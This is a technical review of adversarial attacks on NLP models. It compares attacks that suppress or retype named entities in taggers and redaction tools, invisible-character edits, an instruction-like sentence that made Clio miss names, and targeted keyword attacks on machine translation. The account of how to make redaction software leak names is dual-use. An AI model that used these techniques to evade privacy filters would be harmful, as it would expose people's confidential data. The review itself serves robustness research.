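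With two words the success rate was 45%, and with three it was 54%. Jin and colleagues compare the 54% with BERT-Attack's 44%, since both attacks changed 22% of the tokens. But their attack was allowed to replace names with others of the same category, while BERT-Attack could not change names. Their comparison also omits the version of DeepWordBug that could edit names, which reached 78%. It is unclear how much of the 10-point gain comes from choosing words better and how much from being allowed to replace names.

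The wrong tags are shown only in a few examples. When the attack changed "the" to "my" before "China News", the model tagged the organisation as a work of art. When it changed "Beijing Municipality" to "Berlin Municipality", the model tagged it as an organisation instead of a place. In both sentences, edits by the older RockNER method made the model output O, the tag for no entity. Two hand-picked sentences can't show how often each outcome occurs.

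*Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* reports even less about the output, because it measures only the fall in F1. The paper compares five ways of choosing which context words to change, including random choice, grammatical links to the name, and gradients. Changing five words per sentence lowered F1 by 10% to 20%. Gradients and random choice lowered it the most, but random choice preserved less of the sentence's meaning. Because a careless edit can change the true label, the method replaces words with synonyms or with suggestions from a language model.

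A fall in F1 can have different causes. If a tagger starts out perfect and its F1 falls to 90%, it may have given 10 in 100 names the wrong type, since each error of this kind lowers both precision and recall. It may instead have missed 18 in 100 names, which lowers only recall, or found every name and wrongly tagged 22 other phrases as names. An attacker who wants to hide names would care which of these happened.

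### What adversarial training changes

In adversarial training, developers add attacked texts with their correct tags to the training data and train the model again. Simoncini and Spanakis tested this on a tagger they had trained on 5,000 examples, a third of the CoNLL-2003 training data. They attacked the tagger on its own training texts, added some of the attacked texts to the training data, retrained the tagger, and repeated the attack on the test samples.

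| Attack | Added examples | Success rate | F1 on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, may edit names | 0 | 89% | 51% |
| DeepWordBug, may edit names | 500 | 84% | 72% |
| DeepWordBug, may edit names | 2,000 | 82% | 79% |
| BERT-Attack | 0 | 20% | 89% |
| BERT-Attack | 500 | 16% | 94% |
| BERT-Attack | 1,000 | 12% | 94% |

On ordinary text, F1 was 90% or 91% for every version of the tagger, so the protection cost almost nothing in accuracy.

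Against DeepWordBug, the tagger's F1 rose by 28 points after retraining, while the attack's success rate fell by only 7. The retrained tagger got far more names right, but the attack could still usually find one that it got wrong. The improvement is therefore large for a user who needs most of the names but small for one who can't tolerate any errors.

The scoring function may account for part of this difference, because these runs used the plain version, which counts switches between B and I as errors. With 2,000 added examples, the success rate and the share of wrong entities in successful samples (67%) imply that about 55% of entities were wrong. But recall was 79%, so the tagger missed only 21%. Switches that the standard scorer doesn't count as errors would explain the discrepancy, though Simoncini and Spanakis don't discuss it.

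Jin and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised F1 under attack by about 8% on CoNLL-2003 and by about 18% on OntoNotes 5.0, a larger corpus with 18 entity types. In both papers, the added training examples came from the same kind of attack that the retrained model then faced, so the gains may be smaller against other attacks. Neither paper reports whether training more often prevented missed names or wrong types.

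### Counting the errors by kind

Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, compares two taggers for Polish: Liner2, which uses a CRF, and WiNER, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT. For each, he separately counts names the tagger missed completely, names it found only in part, and names it gave the right boundaries but the wrong type.

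Both taggers ran behind an interface that returned no scores, so Walkowiak couldn't use a function like SeqAttack's. To find influential context words, he masked one word at a time and counted how many entities in the output changed. He then replaced one context word near a name. In a separate attack, he replaced a name with another of the same class. Replacing context words lowered F1 by at most 4 points, while replacing names lowered it by 10 to 18.

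These are the results for replaced names on KPWr, a corpus of mixed Polish texts:

| | Liner2 before | Liner2 after | WiNER before | WiNER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 86% | 76% | 89% | 71% |
| Missed completely | 33.6% | 22.2% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Found in part | 6.2% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 22.2% |
| Wrong type | 13.4% | 4.2% | 15.5% | 6.5% |

The most common new error was finding only part of a name, such as "Silesia" in "Lower Silesia". This corresponds to changing the tag of only one word in the "New York" example. Pure type errors became rarer for both taggers. Walkowiak suggests that the attacks turned earlier type errors into full or partial omissions, which his type count excludes.

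Walkowiak concludes that the CRF tagger is more robust, because its F1 fell less and ended higher. But he also warns that attacks on taggers can make anonymisation software leak confidential names, and the CRF tagger missed more names. Under attack, Liner2 missed 22.2% of names completely and WiNER missed 8.7%. On the second corpus, of economic texts, the figures were 23.9% and 6.5%. The transformer is therefore the better choice for a user who fears suppression, even though it lost more F1.

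The evidence for either conclusion is limited. The results varied so much between samples that the standard deviations are about as large as the averages. The attack also appears to have reduced Liner2's complete misses on KPWr by a third, which suggests that the mix of names wasn't quite the same before and after. The two taggers differ in much more than the CRF. Walkowiak also counts all wrong types together and doesn't report which type the model output, so we can't tell from his figures how hard it is to produce a chosen type.

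### Redaction software and language models

Much recent testing concerns software that finds and removes personal data. If such a program covers everything it finds with the same black bar, giving a name the wrong type does no harm, so the error that matters is suppression.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a sequence labeller of this sort, with four position tags for each of eight kinds of personal data, plus O. It picks the best whole sequence of tags and excludes ill-formed ones. Users can adjust the transition scores to discourage long runs of O, which should make suppression harder but also causes more false redactions.

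*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports adversarial tests that disguised personal data in fixed ways, without searching for the edit that works best against the model. Recall was 69% when the text described the data misleadingly, for instance by calling an account number a dice-roll sequence. It was 63% with unusual spacing and 67% with digits spelled out as words, but 91% with look-alike characters. On a separate set of simple English sentences that named the kind of data just before it appeared, recall was 86%.

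De Bourcy and colleagues report precision and recall for these tests, but show the wrong tags in only one example. In it, they split a web address over several lines, and the model tagged two pieces, "marissa" and "carter-1987", as a person's name. A redactor would still cover those pieces, but with the wrong label. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a broader evaluation without attacks, covers 32 datasets and finds that regular formats are easier to detect, with e-mail addresses the easiest and personal names the hardest.

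Counting a document as a failure after one error favours an attacker even more when documents are long. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested redaction for race-blind charging decisions, without any attack. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, the older program Presidio in 71.3%, and GABRIEL, a tool used here with the language model GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. If errors were independent, a program that misses 5% of names would miss at least one in 64% of documents with twenty names. An attack's success rate on such documents would therefore mean little without the failure rate on unedited text.

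Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked more closely at the kinds of error, using messy text rather than deliberate attacks. They tested Presidio, the tagger spaCy and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on run-on sentences, typing errors, abbreviations and similar irregularities. On this text, spaCy mostly failed to recognise unfamiliar place names, and its recall for locations fell from 72.5% to 45.7%. Qwen more often confused types. Its recall for credit card numbers fell from 100% to 54.3%, largely because it labelled them as social security numbers. It also often included a city in a longer address instead of listing it as a location.

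These are natural counterparts of suppression and replacement, with different consequences. Zafar and Nowaczyk count every item that Qwen failed to label correctly, 21.3% of the total, as exposed. But a redactor that covers every detected item would still hide a credit card number labelled as a social security number, so the real exposure should be lower. They report which confusions were frequent but don't give a full count of each wrong type.

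The danger for a phishing detector is that it fails to recognise the sender's claimed identity. *PiMRef* (2025) attacks the NER component of such a detector with inserted words, typing errors and paraphrases, and finds it generally robust. It measures how often the model still identifies and classifies the entity correctly, which counts errors without distinguishing between kinds of error.

Language models that extract names usually return a list of names instead of tagging every word, so a suppressed name is missing from the list. SeqAttack's function can't be applied directly to these models because it needs the probability of each correct tag. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium.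 They put the names into short texts where each could refer to either a person or a thing. Recall was 20% to 40% lower than for common first names, though newer models generally did better than older ones.

One such name is Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. In a sentence about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, popular language models classified the name as a substance. Pham and colleagues measure only whether the model recognized each name as a person's, so their recall figures don't separate names the model overlooked from names it took for something else.

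Pham and colleagues also added sentences that look like instructions, such as a user's request to keep the term "Adomite" intact when rephrasing a text. In Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing user conversations while trying to protect privacy, this could make the ambiguous names four times as likely to be missed. They call these instructions benign because the user means no harm, but an attacker could write the same sentence to keep a chosen name from being detected, without searching for the right word to edit.

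## Attacks that must leave the right answer unchanged

An edit that changes a tagger's output is an attack only if the new output is wrong, and some edits change which output is right. In *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) describe a general-purpose attack program that turned "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" into "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics". Soccer isn't a place, so a tagger that outputs O for it has made no mistake. In a Chinese sentence, the program replaced "world", which was outside every entity, with "WTO", which is an organisation. Yang and colleagues call this problem label shift.

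The definitions of success must therefore use the right tag after the edit, y(x'), which may differ from the original tag y. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x') ≠ y(x'), and a targeted attack succeeds if f(x') = t and t ≠ y(x'). Every targeted success is still an untargeted one. But an automatic test usually compares the output only with the original tag, so it wrongly counts "soccer" tagged O as a success.

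Edits that change the right answer can inflate success rates a lot, even for classifiers that give a whole text one label. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) includes a small human check on sentences from financial news. Only 59% of the sentences edited by the new attack kept their original label, compared with 50% for the most successful rival attack. A plain paraphrasing model kept the label every time, but its attacks succeeded about one eighth as often. Published label-preservation rates vary widely because researchers have no standard way to measure them.

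### Why replacement is affected most

"Liverpool" refers to a city in "He lives in Liverpool" but to a football club in "He plays for Liverpool", where the right tag is organisation. Taggers learn to associate words like "plays for" with organisations because they usually do indicate one. An attacker who looks for context words that raise the organisation score will therefore often find words that make organisation the right tag.

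*Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* gives the example of "Wilson", a company in a sentence about rackets. Replacing "rackets" with "guidance" makes Wilson a person, so a tagger that outputs PER is right, although the test data still label the name as an organisation.

Suppression is much less prone to this problem as long as the name stays in the text. Liverpool may be a city or a club, but hardly any context makes it an ordinary word, so O is still the wrong label. If the attacker is allowed to edit the name, suppression loses this advantage, as in the "soccer" example.

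Suppose that an attack on 100 names appears to suppress 40 and replace 30, but that 2 of the suppressions and 15 of the replacements are correct outputs. The real counts are then 38 and 15, so replacement is less than half as successful as suppression, not three quarters as successful as it first appeared. These figures are invented, but any test that lets the context change freely is likely to make the targeted overhead of replacement look smaller than it is.

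### Synonyms around the name

Dirkson and colleagues limited their context attack to synonyms so that the right tags would stay the same. They tested BERT and two versions trained on scientific text, BioBERT and SciBERT. The attack made the models get 20.2% to 45.0% of entities completely wrong and a further 29.3% to 53.3% partly wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

"Partly wrong" means the model mislabelled at least half of a name's words but not all of them. For a two-word name, that is exactly one word, which is enough to meet the goal of causing any error but not the goals of suppression or replacement, as in the "New York" example.

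Multiplying the complete success rate by the shares of missed names and type errors gives the following percentages of all attacked entities, for the original BERT:

| Dataset | Missed completely | Wrong type | Partly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 17% | 19% | 51% |
| W-NUT 2017 (online discussions) | 26% | 16% | 52% |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 35% | 4% | 46% |
| NCBI (diseases only) | 20% | 0% | 29% |

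Once the search had changed some of the tags in a name, it targeted only the words that still had the right tag, and continued until their tags changed too or it ran out of context words. The last column therefore mostly contains names for which the attack tried but failed to change every tag. This fits the calculation for "New York", where most of the difficulty comes from the word that is harder to change. A better search might change every tag in more of these names, since this one chose one synonym at a time and never revised a choice.

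Whether an attack makes the model miss a name or give it the wrong type depends heavily on the entity types in the dataset. On BC5CDR, the attack made the model miss a name about nine times as often as it made the model confuse a chemical with a disease. In CoNLL-2003, people, places and organisations share many names and contexts, so a wrong type more often scores close to the right one.

Some of the CoNLL type errors may also be correct outputs. More than 75% of the successful attacks on the two general datasets changed a single word. The words that mattered most were usually one or two words away from the name, and many were verbs. Human readers use the same words to decide whether Liverpool is a city or a club.

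The synonym rule reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Dirkson and colleagues accepted pairs such as "bought" and "obtained" and excluded "bought" and "forfeited". But the candidates for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "paddled". In "to vie for top UN post", the attack replaced "vie" with "existence", because "vie" means "life" in French. Human judges rated the sentences for grammar on a five-point scale. On CoNLL-2003, one judge's average fell from 3.51 to 3.05 and the other's from 4.34 to 3.68. The judges didn't check the tags, so we can't tell from their ratings how many type errors were real.

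In *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, replacing words with a language model's suggestions lowered F1 much more than replacing them with synonyms, and left the sentences only slightly less similar to the originals. Part of the larger drop could be label shift, because a language model suggests words that fit the sentence, and "guidance" may fit as well as "rackets".

### Swapping one name for another

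Dirkson and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the context and swapping the name for another of the same type. For each name they drew 50 candidates from the dataset and discarded those that changed the sentence's computed meaning too much. At least one of the remaining names fooled BERT for 97.5% of entities on CoNLL-2003, 89.5% on W-NUT and more than 99% on the two medical datasets.

On CoNLL-2003, 79% of these successes were wrong types and 21% were missed names, so type errors made up a larger share than with context changes. But the split varied by about 12 percentage points between three trained copies of the model, and on W-NUT 71% of the successes were missed names. The attack counted any wrong type as a success, so the 79% does not measure how easily an attacker could obtain a particular one.

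Replacing a name with another from a list of the same type doesn't guarantee that the right tag stays the same. Dirkson and colleagues cite the change from "Washington administration" to "Clinton administration" as an example of a close substitute, but if the data labelled Washington as a place, a tagger that marks Clinton as a person is correct. Name swaps are also of limited use to an attacker, because someone who wants to hide the name "Japan" gains nothing when the tagger misses a different country. The test therefore measures how well a model handles unfamiliar names more than what an attacker can do to a given text.

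*RockNER* (2021) makes finer distinctions. Its method looks up each name in the public database Wikidata and replaces it with another from the same narrow class, such as "Beijing" with "Bari", which are both big cities. The researchers kept only names that the tested models got wrong when the name stood alone, so the results are worse than random swaps would give. They also replaced context words, using BERT's 100th to 200th guesses for each gap. These are F1 scores on OntoNotes, where RoBERTa is a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT:

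| Model | Original | Names swapped | Context changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older neural tagger with a CRF | 84.6% | 40.5% | 77.3% | 32.4% |
| BERT with a CRF | 90.6% | 59.2% | 85.8% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa with a CRF | 92.4% | 63.4% | 87.2% | 58.5% |

Name swaps and context changes exposed different weaknesses. Of the names that either attack caused the model to get wrong, only 4% were the same for both. The context figures are less trustworthy than the name figures, because a guess that ranks so low may not mean anything like the original word.

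With both attacks combined, RoBERTa gave a wrong type to 14.3% of entities, up from 4.5%, and missed 10.8%, up from 7.1%. The largest single increase was in labelling natural features such as mountains and lakes (LOC) as countries or cities (GPE). CoNLL-2003 has one tag for both, so the same confusion wouldn't count as an error there. How often an attack causes wrong types therefore depends partly on how finely the annotators divided the types.

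Extra training data helped a little. RoBERTa's F1 on swapped names was 63.4% without it. Adding copies of the training sentences with random letters in place of the names raised F1 to 66.3%, and instead adding sentences with names swapped for others of the same type raised it to 64.7%.

### When the right tag is meant to change

*Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack* (Das and Paik, 2022) uses four simple rules to attack four popular taggers. The first removes all capital letters, and the second capitalises random words. Both caused large falls in F1, although the correct tags stay the same.

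The third rule swaps names across types, for instance putting "London" where "Alice" stood, which makes it hard to say which tag is right. Das and Paik describe the context as an attempt to fool the tagger, which implies that "London" should still be tagged as a place. But they interpret the fall in F1 as a sign that taggers ignore context, which implies that it should now be tagged as a person. Human readers might disagree about the tag, since a person can be called London. The fourth rule moves names to random positions, which usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, and Das and Paik count a large fall in F1 as a good sign for this rule.

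An edit that changes the right answer can still be a fair test if the tester knows the new answer. *NatLogAttack* (2023) uses such edits for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In its "label-preserving" mode, the right answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. In its "label-flipping" mode, the right answer changes and the model's answer stays the same. In one example, RoBERTa still labelled the second sentence as following from the first after an edit had made them contradictory.

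A label-flipping attack on a tagger would change the text so that "Liverpool" meant the club instead of the city, and would succeed if the tagger still labelled it a place. The wrong tag is the original one, so this attack suits someone who wants the tagger to keep its old tag after the meaning has changed, but not someone who wants a new tag for a name whose meaning is unchanged.

### One inserted word

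Yang and colleagues keep the true tags fixed by staying away from the names. Their attack copies the first or last word of a name and inserts the copy elsewhere in the sentence, outside a margin of two words around every name. It tries every permitted position and both end words of every name until one of these things happens:

- A tag changes on a word more than two places from the inserted one.
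- The tag of the inserted word changes when the attack hides the original name.

In their example of the first, the model recognises "Paul Fischer" as a person until the attack adds an extra "Fischer" at the start of the sentence. The model then misses the full name, which is a suppression. In their example of the second, a sentence mentions South Korea and also contains a stray "South", which the model wrongly tags as a place. This extra entity disappears when the attack hides "South Korea".

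The attack exploits how heavily taggers rely on the words at the ends of names. Hiding these words lowered RoBERTa's probability for the right type by nearly 50% on the English OntoNotes data. On MSRA, a Chinese news corpus, the drop was more than five times as large as the drop from hiding inner words.

For RoBERTa, the results were:

| Dataset | Sentences with a success | Names that triggered the first change | Names that triggered the second |
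|---|---|---|---|
| W-NUT 2017 | 67.1% | 41.0% | 67.9% |
| OntoNotes, English | 70.0% | 17.1% | 52.6% |
| MSRA, Chinese | 91.7% | 37.1% | 76.8% |
| OntoNotes, Chinese | 86.9% | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Neither condition requires a chosen tag, so the attack is untargeted. Missing names, wrong types and false new names all satisfy the first condition, and Yang and colleagues don't count them separately. An attacker who wants to change an existing name can't use the second. On English OntoNotes, this leaves the 17.1%, an upper limit on the share of names that could trigger a suppression or a replacement in this search.

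Yang and colleagues claim that their method avoids label shift perfectly because it compares two outputs of the same model, never an output with an outdated tag. But this comparison doesn't show that either output is wrong. If the model corrects an earlier mistake after the insertion, the correction counts as a successful attack under the first condition. As for the second condition, a human reader might also take a stray "South" to mean South Korea when the full name is nearby and a direction when it isn't.

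Yang and colleagues' comparison with earlier attacks has a similar weakness. On English OntoNotes, their attack succeeded on 70.0% of sentences, CLARE on 55.0% and RockNER on 17.1%. They counted any change in the tags as a success for the two older attacks, so label shift inflates those attacks' rates. But only their own attack could also succeed through the second condition, which makes the comparison unfair in both directions.

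To explain the errors, they compared the model's internal vector for the inserted word with and without the original name. The cosine similarity was above 0.93, and they concluded that the vectors barely change and that the final layer, which turns vectors into tags, is fragile. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.93 are 37% of that length apart, so the final layer may be less fragile than they concluded.

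Yang and colleagues also tested defences on BERT. Hiding the end words of names in 30% of cases during training lowered the attack's success rate on English OntoNotes from 73.2% to 63.7% and reduced F1 on ordinary text by only 0.4 points. On the Chinese data, the same training raised the success rate from 85.5% to 87.1%. Training on attacked sentences lowered the success rate on the Chinese data to 77.7% and reduced F1 by about one point, but on the English data it reduced F1 from 89.2% to 75.4%.

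### Edits that a reader can't see

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, changed how the computer stores a sentence without changing how it looks. They used invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, and control codes that reorder or delete characters. Because the reader sees the same words as before, the attack can push the model towards labelling a name "organisation" without changing the correct label.

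This assumes that the visible text determines the right answer. In one of their examples, the account number on screen differs from the stored one, and the translation program uses the stored one. The program handles its input correctly, but the result is wrong for anyone who relies on the displayed number.

Their NER attack was targeted, aiming at each of the four entity types in turn. They ran it against a BERT tagger on the first 500 entries of the CoNLL-2003 test data. With up to five edits, the best technique succeeded in 90.2% of cases, while invisible characters had no effect on this model. The later version of the attack in TextAttack also requires the user to name a target type.

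But the attack counted as successful if at least one token anywhere in the output had the target type. For the sentence about Ekeus, 3,959,426 of the 4,782,969 possible outputs contain an organisation tag, including the correct output, because the U.N. is an organisation. Only 531,441 tag Baghdad as B-ORG. The attacker chose a type but not which name should receive it, and some sentences may have contained that type before any edit. Boucher and colleagues chose this loose criterion because their edits often change how the model splits words, so the tags before and after no longer line up. The 90.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often an attack can change a chosen name to a target type. O wasn't among the targets, so the success rate for suppression wasn't measured either.

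Boucher and colleagues tested both untargeted and targeted attacks on language inference, using a RoBERTa model that chooses among three answers. In the untargeted test, on 500 sentence pairs, accuracy fell sharply after a single edit. They say that their untargeted attacks across all tasks brought performance close to zero. In the targeted test, they tried to make the model give each of the three answers for 100 pairs. Up to 80.0% of these attacks succeeded with five edits, or 79.6% when the attacker saw only the model's answer and not its probabilities.

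One of the three targets is the right answer, so about 33% of the attacks should succeed with no edits at all. The average success rate over the three targets is 80%, so even if every attack aimed at the right answer succeeded, those aimed at the two wrong answers must have succeeded at least (3 × 80 − 100)/2 = 70% of the time on average. If the untargeted attack nearly always succeeded, choosing the wrong answer in advance lowered the success rate by at most about 30 percentage points. But this is an easy test for a targeted attack, because with only two wrong answers, an untargeted attack would produce the chosen one about half the time.

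Boucher and colleagues ran only the targeted attack in a test on six emotions, and up to 79.2% of attempts succeeded. By the same calculation, the average for the five wrong emotions was at least 75%. Having more wrong answers evidently didn't make it hard to make the model give a chosen one, although the model and the texts were different too.

Defenders can counter these edits in a way that doesn't work for synonyms. Boucher and colleagues rendered each text as an image and read it back with character recognition, so that the model received only what a reader would see. On a translation model, this stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It also lowered translation quality on unedited text by 6.2%, because the character recognition made mistakes. Other defences require less computation: stripping invisible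 characters, putting reordered text back into its displayed order, and mapping look-alike letters to their usual forms. Mapping look-alike letters is the hardest of these because Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, contains so many.

All these attack rates were measured on BERT, its successors from 2019 and 2020, or taggers older than BERT. Look-alike characters did comparatively little damage in the 2026 tests of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but those tests used fixed substitutions, whereas Boucher and colleagues searched for the edits that worked best against each model.

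## Removing a word and replacing it in machine translation

None of these studies of taggers compared suppression and replacement on the same model. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) made a similar comparison for translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. One of their attacks removes a chosen word from the translation, and another replaces it with a second chosen word.

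A translation model writes one word at a time, and at each step it scores every word in its fixed vocabulary, much as a tagger scores its nine tags. With greedy decoding, the simplest method, it outputs the highest-scoring word. Translation isn't sequence labelling, because its output can differ from the input in length and word order. But because the scoring is similar, translation shows what happens to an attacker's goals when there are tens of thousands of wrong answers instead of eight.

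### Two loss functions

Let p(w) be the probability that the model gives to word w at some place in the translation. The loss on w is J(w) = −log p(w), which is small when the model expects w and large when it doesn't. If t is the word in the original translation and t' is the word the attacker wants instead, the two objectives are:

- Removal: make J(t) as large as possible.
- Replacement: make J(t') as small as possible.

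Raising J(t) takes probability away from t, but any other word may receive it. Suppose the model gives "therapist" a probability of 0.50, "doctor" 0.30 and "psychopath" 0.01 (invented figures). An edit that changes these to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.01 removes "therapist", because the model now writes "doctor". The same edit doesn't help an attacker who wants "psychopath", which must become more probable than every other word in the vocabulary. The replacement objective omits t because no other word, including t, can have the highest probability once p(t') exceeds one half.

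Ebrahimi and colleagues call removal a "controlled" attack and replacement a "targeted" one. By the definitions used here for taggers, removal is an untargeted attack on one chosen word, since it succeeds whichever other word the model writes instead. For a tagger, the equivalent is causing any error on one chosen entity. Suppression is different because it requires the tag O. Replacing t also removes it, unless the model writes t elsewhere in the sentence, so the best removal attack does at least as well as the best replacement attack under the same rules.

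Both objectives concern a single word. A diagram in Ebrahimi's doctoral thesis (2018) shows that the search does not use the loss on the rest of the translation, so an attack can succeed and still ruin the rest of the sentence.

### Spelling mistakes that change one word

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked models that read the source text character by character and translate TED talks into English. The English vocabulary had 69,000 words for the model translating from French, 66,000 for German and 49,000 for Czech. Each test set contained about 1,100 sentences.

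The attacker had white-box access and could replace, insert, delete or swap characters, up to 20% of the text. The attack used gradients to estimate how much each possible edit would change the loss. In a test on German, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true changes, which was good enough to decide which edits to try first. To remove a word from the translation, the attack used greedy search, making the most promising edit, recomputing the gradients and repeating. To replace one, which Ebrahimi and colleagues considered the hardest goal, it used beam search, keeping the five most promising versions of the text at every step.

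They allowed an edit only if it produced a string outside the model's vocabulary. Otherwise the attack could change the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), and "nude" would then be a correct translation.

In their example of removal, the model translates the name of a woman in a German sentence, Auguste, as "Augustine". When the attack inserted two letters to make "Afuiguste", another name, "Rutgers", replaced "Augustine" in the translation, and every other word stayed the same.

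In their example of replacement, the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut". Before the change, the model translated the description of the man, a violin maker, as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". Afterwards, it produced "a brick maker and a psychopath", which included the attacker's chosen word but also an unintended change from "wizard" to "brick".

### How often each goal succeeded

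To check that the rest of the translation survived, Ebrahimi and colleagues used BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. With T as the original translation, T' as the new one and T* as an ideal result that differs from T only in the attacked word, an attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T') / BLEU(T, T*) ≥ α

A ratio of 1 means that the attack did no more damage than necessary. An unchanged translation would score even higher, so the test makes sense only for attacks that have already changed the word as intended. An attack that replaced "feminist" with "ruin" had a ratio of 1.00, while one that removed a swear word had a ratio of 0.52 and therefore counts as a success at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.6.

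For both goals, the success rate falls as α rises. For replacement, the chosen word was normally the model's second choice, which should be one of the easiest targets. Even so, the graphs for replacement end at 35% for French, 40% for German and 50% for Czech, whereas those for removal extend to 100%. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the success rate for replacement as much lower. When the chosen word was the model's hundredth choice, the rate fell by more than a factor of ten, which puts it below 5% for all three languages.

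The different search methods rule out an exact comparison, but they probably don't explain the gap, because replacement had the stronger search. Removal succeeds if the original word disappears, whereas replacement also requires a particular word to take its place. A likely reason for the gap is that a misspelling that removes the original word often produces some word other than the second choice.

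The targets that the model ranked lowest also needed the most garbled edits. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the model's hundredth choice, the attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". A German reader couldn't recover the original word from this, so it's hard to argue that "competition" is still the right translation.

Causing any error was far easier than removing or replacing a particular word. On unedited French text, the model's BLEU score against human translations was about 37.5. Inserting one character into every word lowered it to 4.7 when gradients chose the characters and to 4.9 when they were random. In German, random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen by gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers on such a fragile system, and recommend attacks with a specific goal. Gradients made a clear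 difference when the goal was to remove a word. Successful attacks on German changed 1.9 characters on average with gradients and 6.5 without.

A large output can thus increase the targeted overhead in two ways. It makes untargeted attacks easier because the model has more places to go wrong, and it makes targeted attacks harder because there are more alternatives to the chosen word. Ebrahimi's thesis compares translation with a classifier that sorts news into four topics. Random character changes fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time, but they badly damaged translations.

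Adversarial training helped against untargeted attacks. After training on a mixture of random, natural and gradient-based misspellings, the French model scored 30.0 under attack instead of 5.4, with no loss on ordinary text. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't repeat the removal and replacement attacks on the retrained models, so whether the training helps against those attacks is unknown.

### A chosen word anywhere in the translation

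Later attacks usually edit whole words and let the chosen word appear anywhere in the output. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, define the loss for a keyword k as

L = min over positions i of [ max over w ≠ k of zᵢ(w) − zᵢ(k) ]

where zᵢ(w) is the score of word w at position i. The part in brackets is the lead of the best rival over k, so the keyword appears as soon as the lead is negative at one position. If there are several keywords, the attack adds up their losses and reserves each position for the first keyword that occupies it, since two keywords would otherwise compete for the same place.

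They tested this on 500 English sentences, averaging 11.5 words, with a model that translates into German. They also tried a "non-overlapping" attack, which must change the word at every position of the translation but can change it to any other word.

| Goal | Success rate | Words changed in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A different word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One chosen keyword | 100% | 1.8 |
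| Two chosen keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three chosen keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Making a translation include one chosen keyword was easier than making it completely different. This is compatible with the inclusion argument because neither goal contains the other. A translation can gain a keyword and keep most of its original words. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the loosest goal, changing the translation in any way, which they considered trivial. They cite an earlier method that did this for 98.8% of translations by changing one input word. Adding a keyword took 1.8 changes, so the targeted attack needed less than one extra change, although the two attacks differ.

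The attack became much harder with more keywords. If each keyword succeeded independently, a 100% success rate for one would imply 100% for three. On news summaries the rate fell even faster, from 99.8% for one keyword to 96.5% for two and 43.0% for three. The keywords have to share a small number of edits and fit into a single output that the model will produce.

These figures come from an older type of network. On a transformer, Cheng and colleagues found a success rate 17% lower for one keyword. They also tried shifting all the word vectors before picking the nearest real words, but this failed on all 100 texts because those words were too far from the solution. Their method therefore returns to real words after every step.

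Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, improved on Seq2Sick by using a language model to judge which words are similar. They attacked transformer models on 1,000 sentences per language and tried to insert either the word for "war" or a word of a given rank. For the ranked word, their attack picks the position where the word of that rank is closest to being chosen.

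| Chosen word | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| 2nd choice | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th choice | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| 100th choice | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

In French, the new attack succeeded more often with less likely words, the opposite of what Ebrahimi and colleagues had found. This is partly because it made larger changes to the sentence. After each failed attempt, it retried with a weaker requirement to stay close to the original, and the average similarity in French fell from 0.91 for the second choice to 0.84 for the hundredth. The success test also did not count damage to the rest of the translation. On the same models, Seq2Sick became somewhat less successful as the rank increased, so the effect of rank depends on the attack as well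 as on the model.

An attack can produce a high-ranking target word without causing a mistake. In one example, the target was "programme", and changing "bureaucracy" to "workforc" at the end of the sentence made the model translate "rescue package" as "programme de sauvetage" instead of "plan de sauvetage". Both are reasonable translations of the phrase.

### Successes that were correct translations

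Allowing an attack to edit any source word creates the same validity problem as in NER, but on a larger scale. To get the German words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into the translation of a sentence about two men in swim trunks, Seq2Sick replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes", which made "Hund" a correct translation of the new source word "dog".

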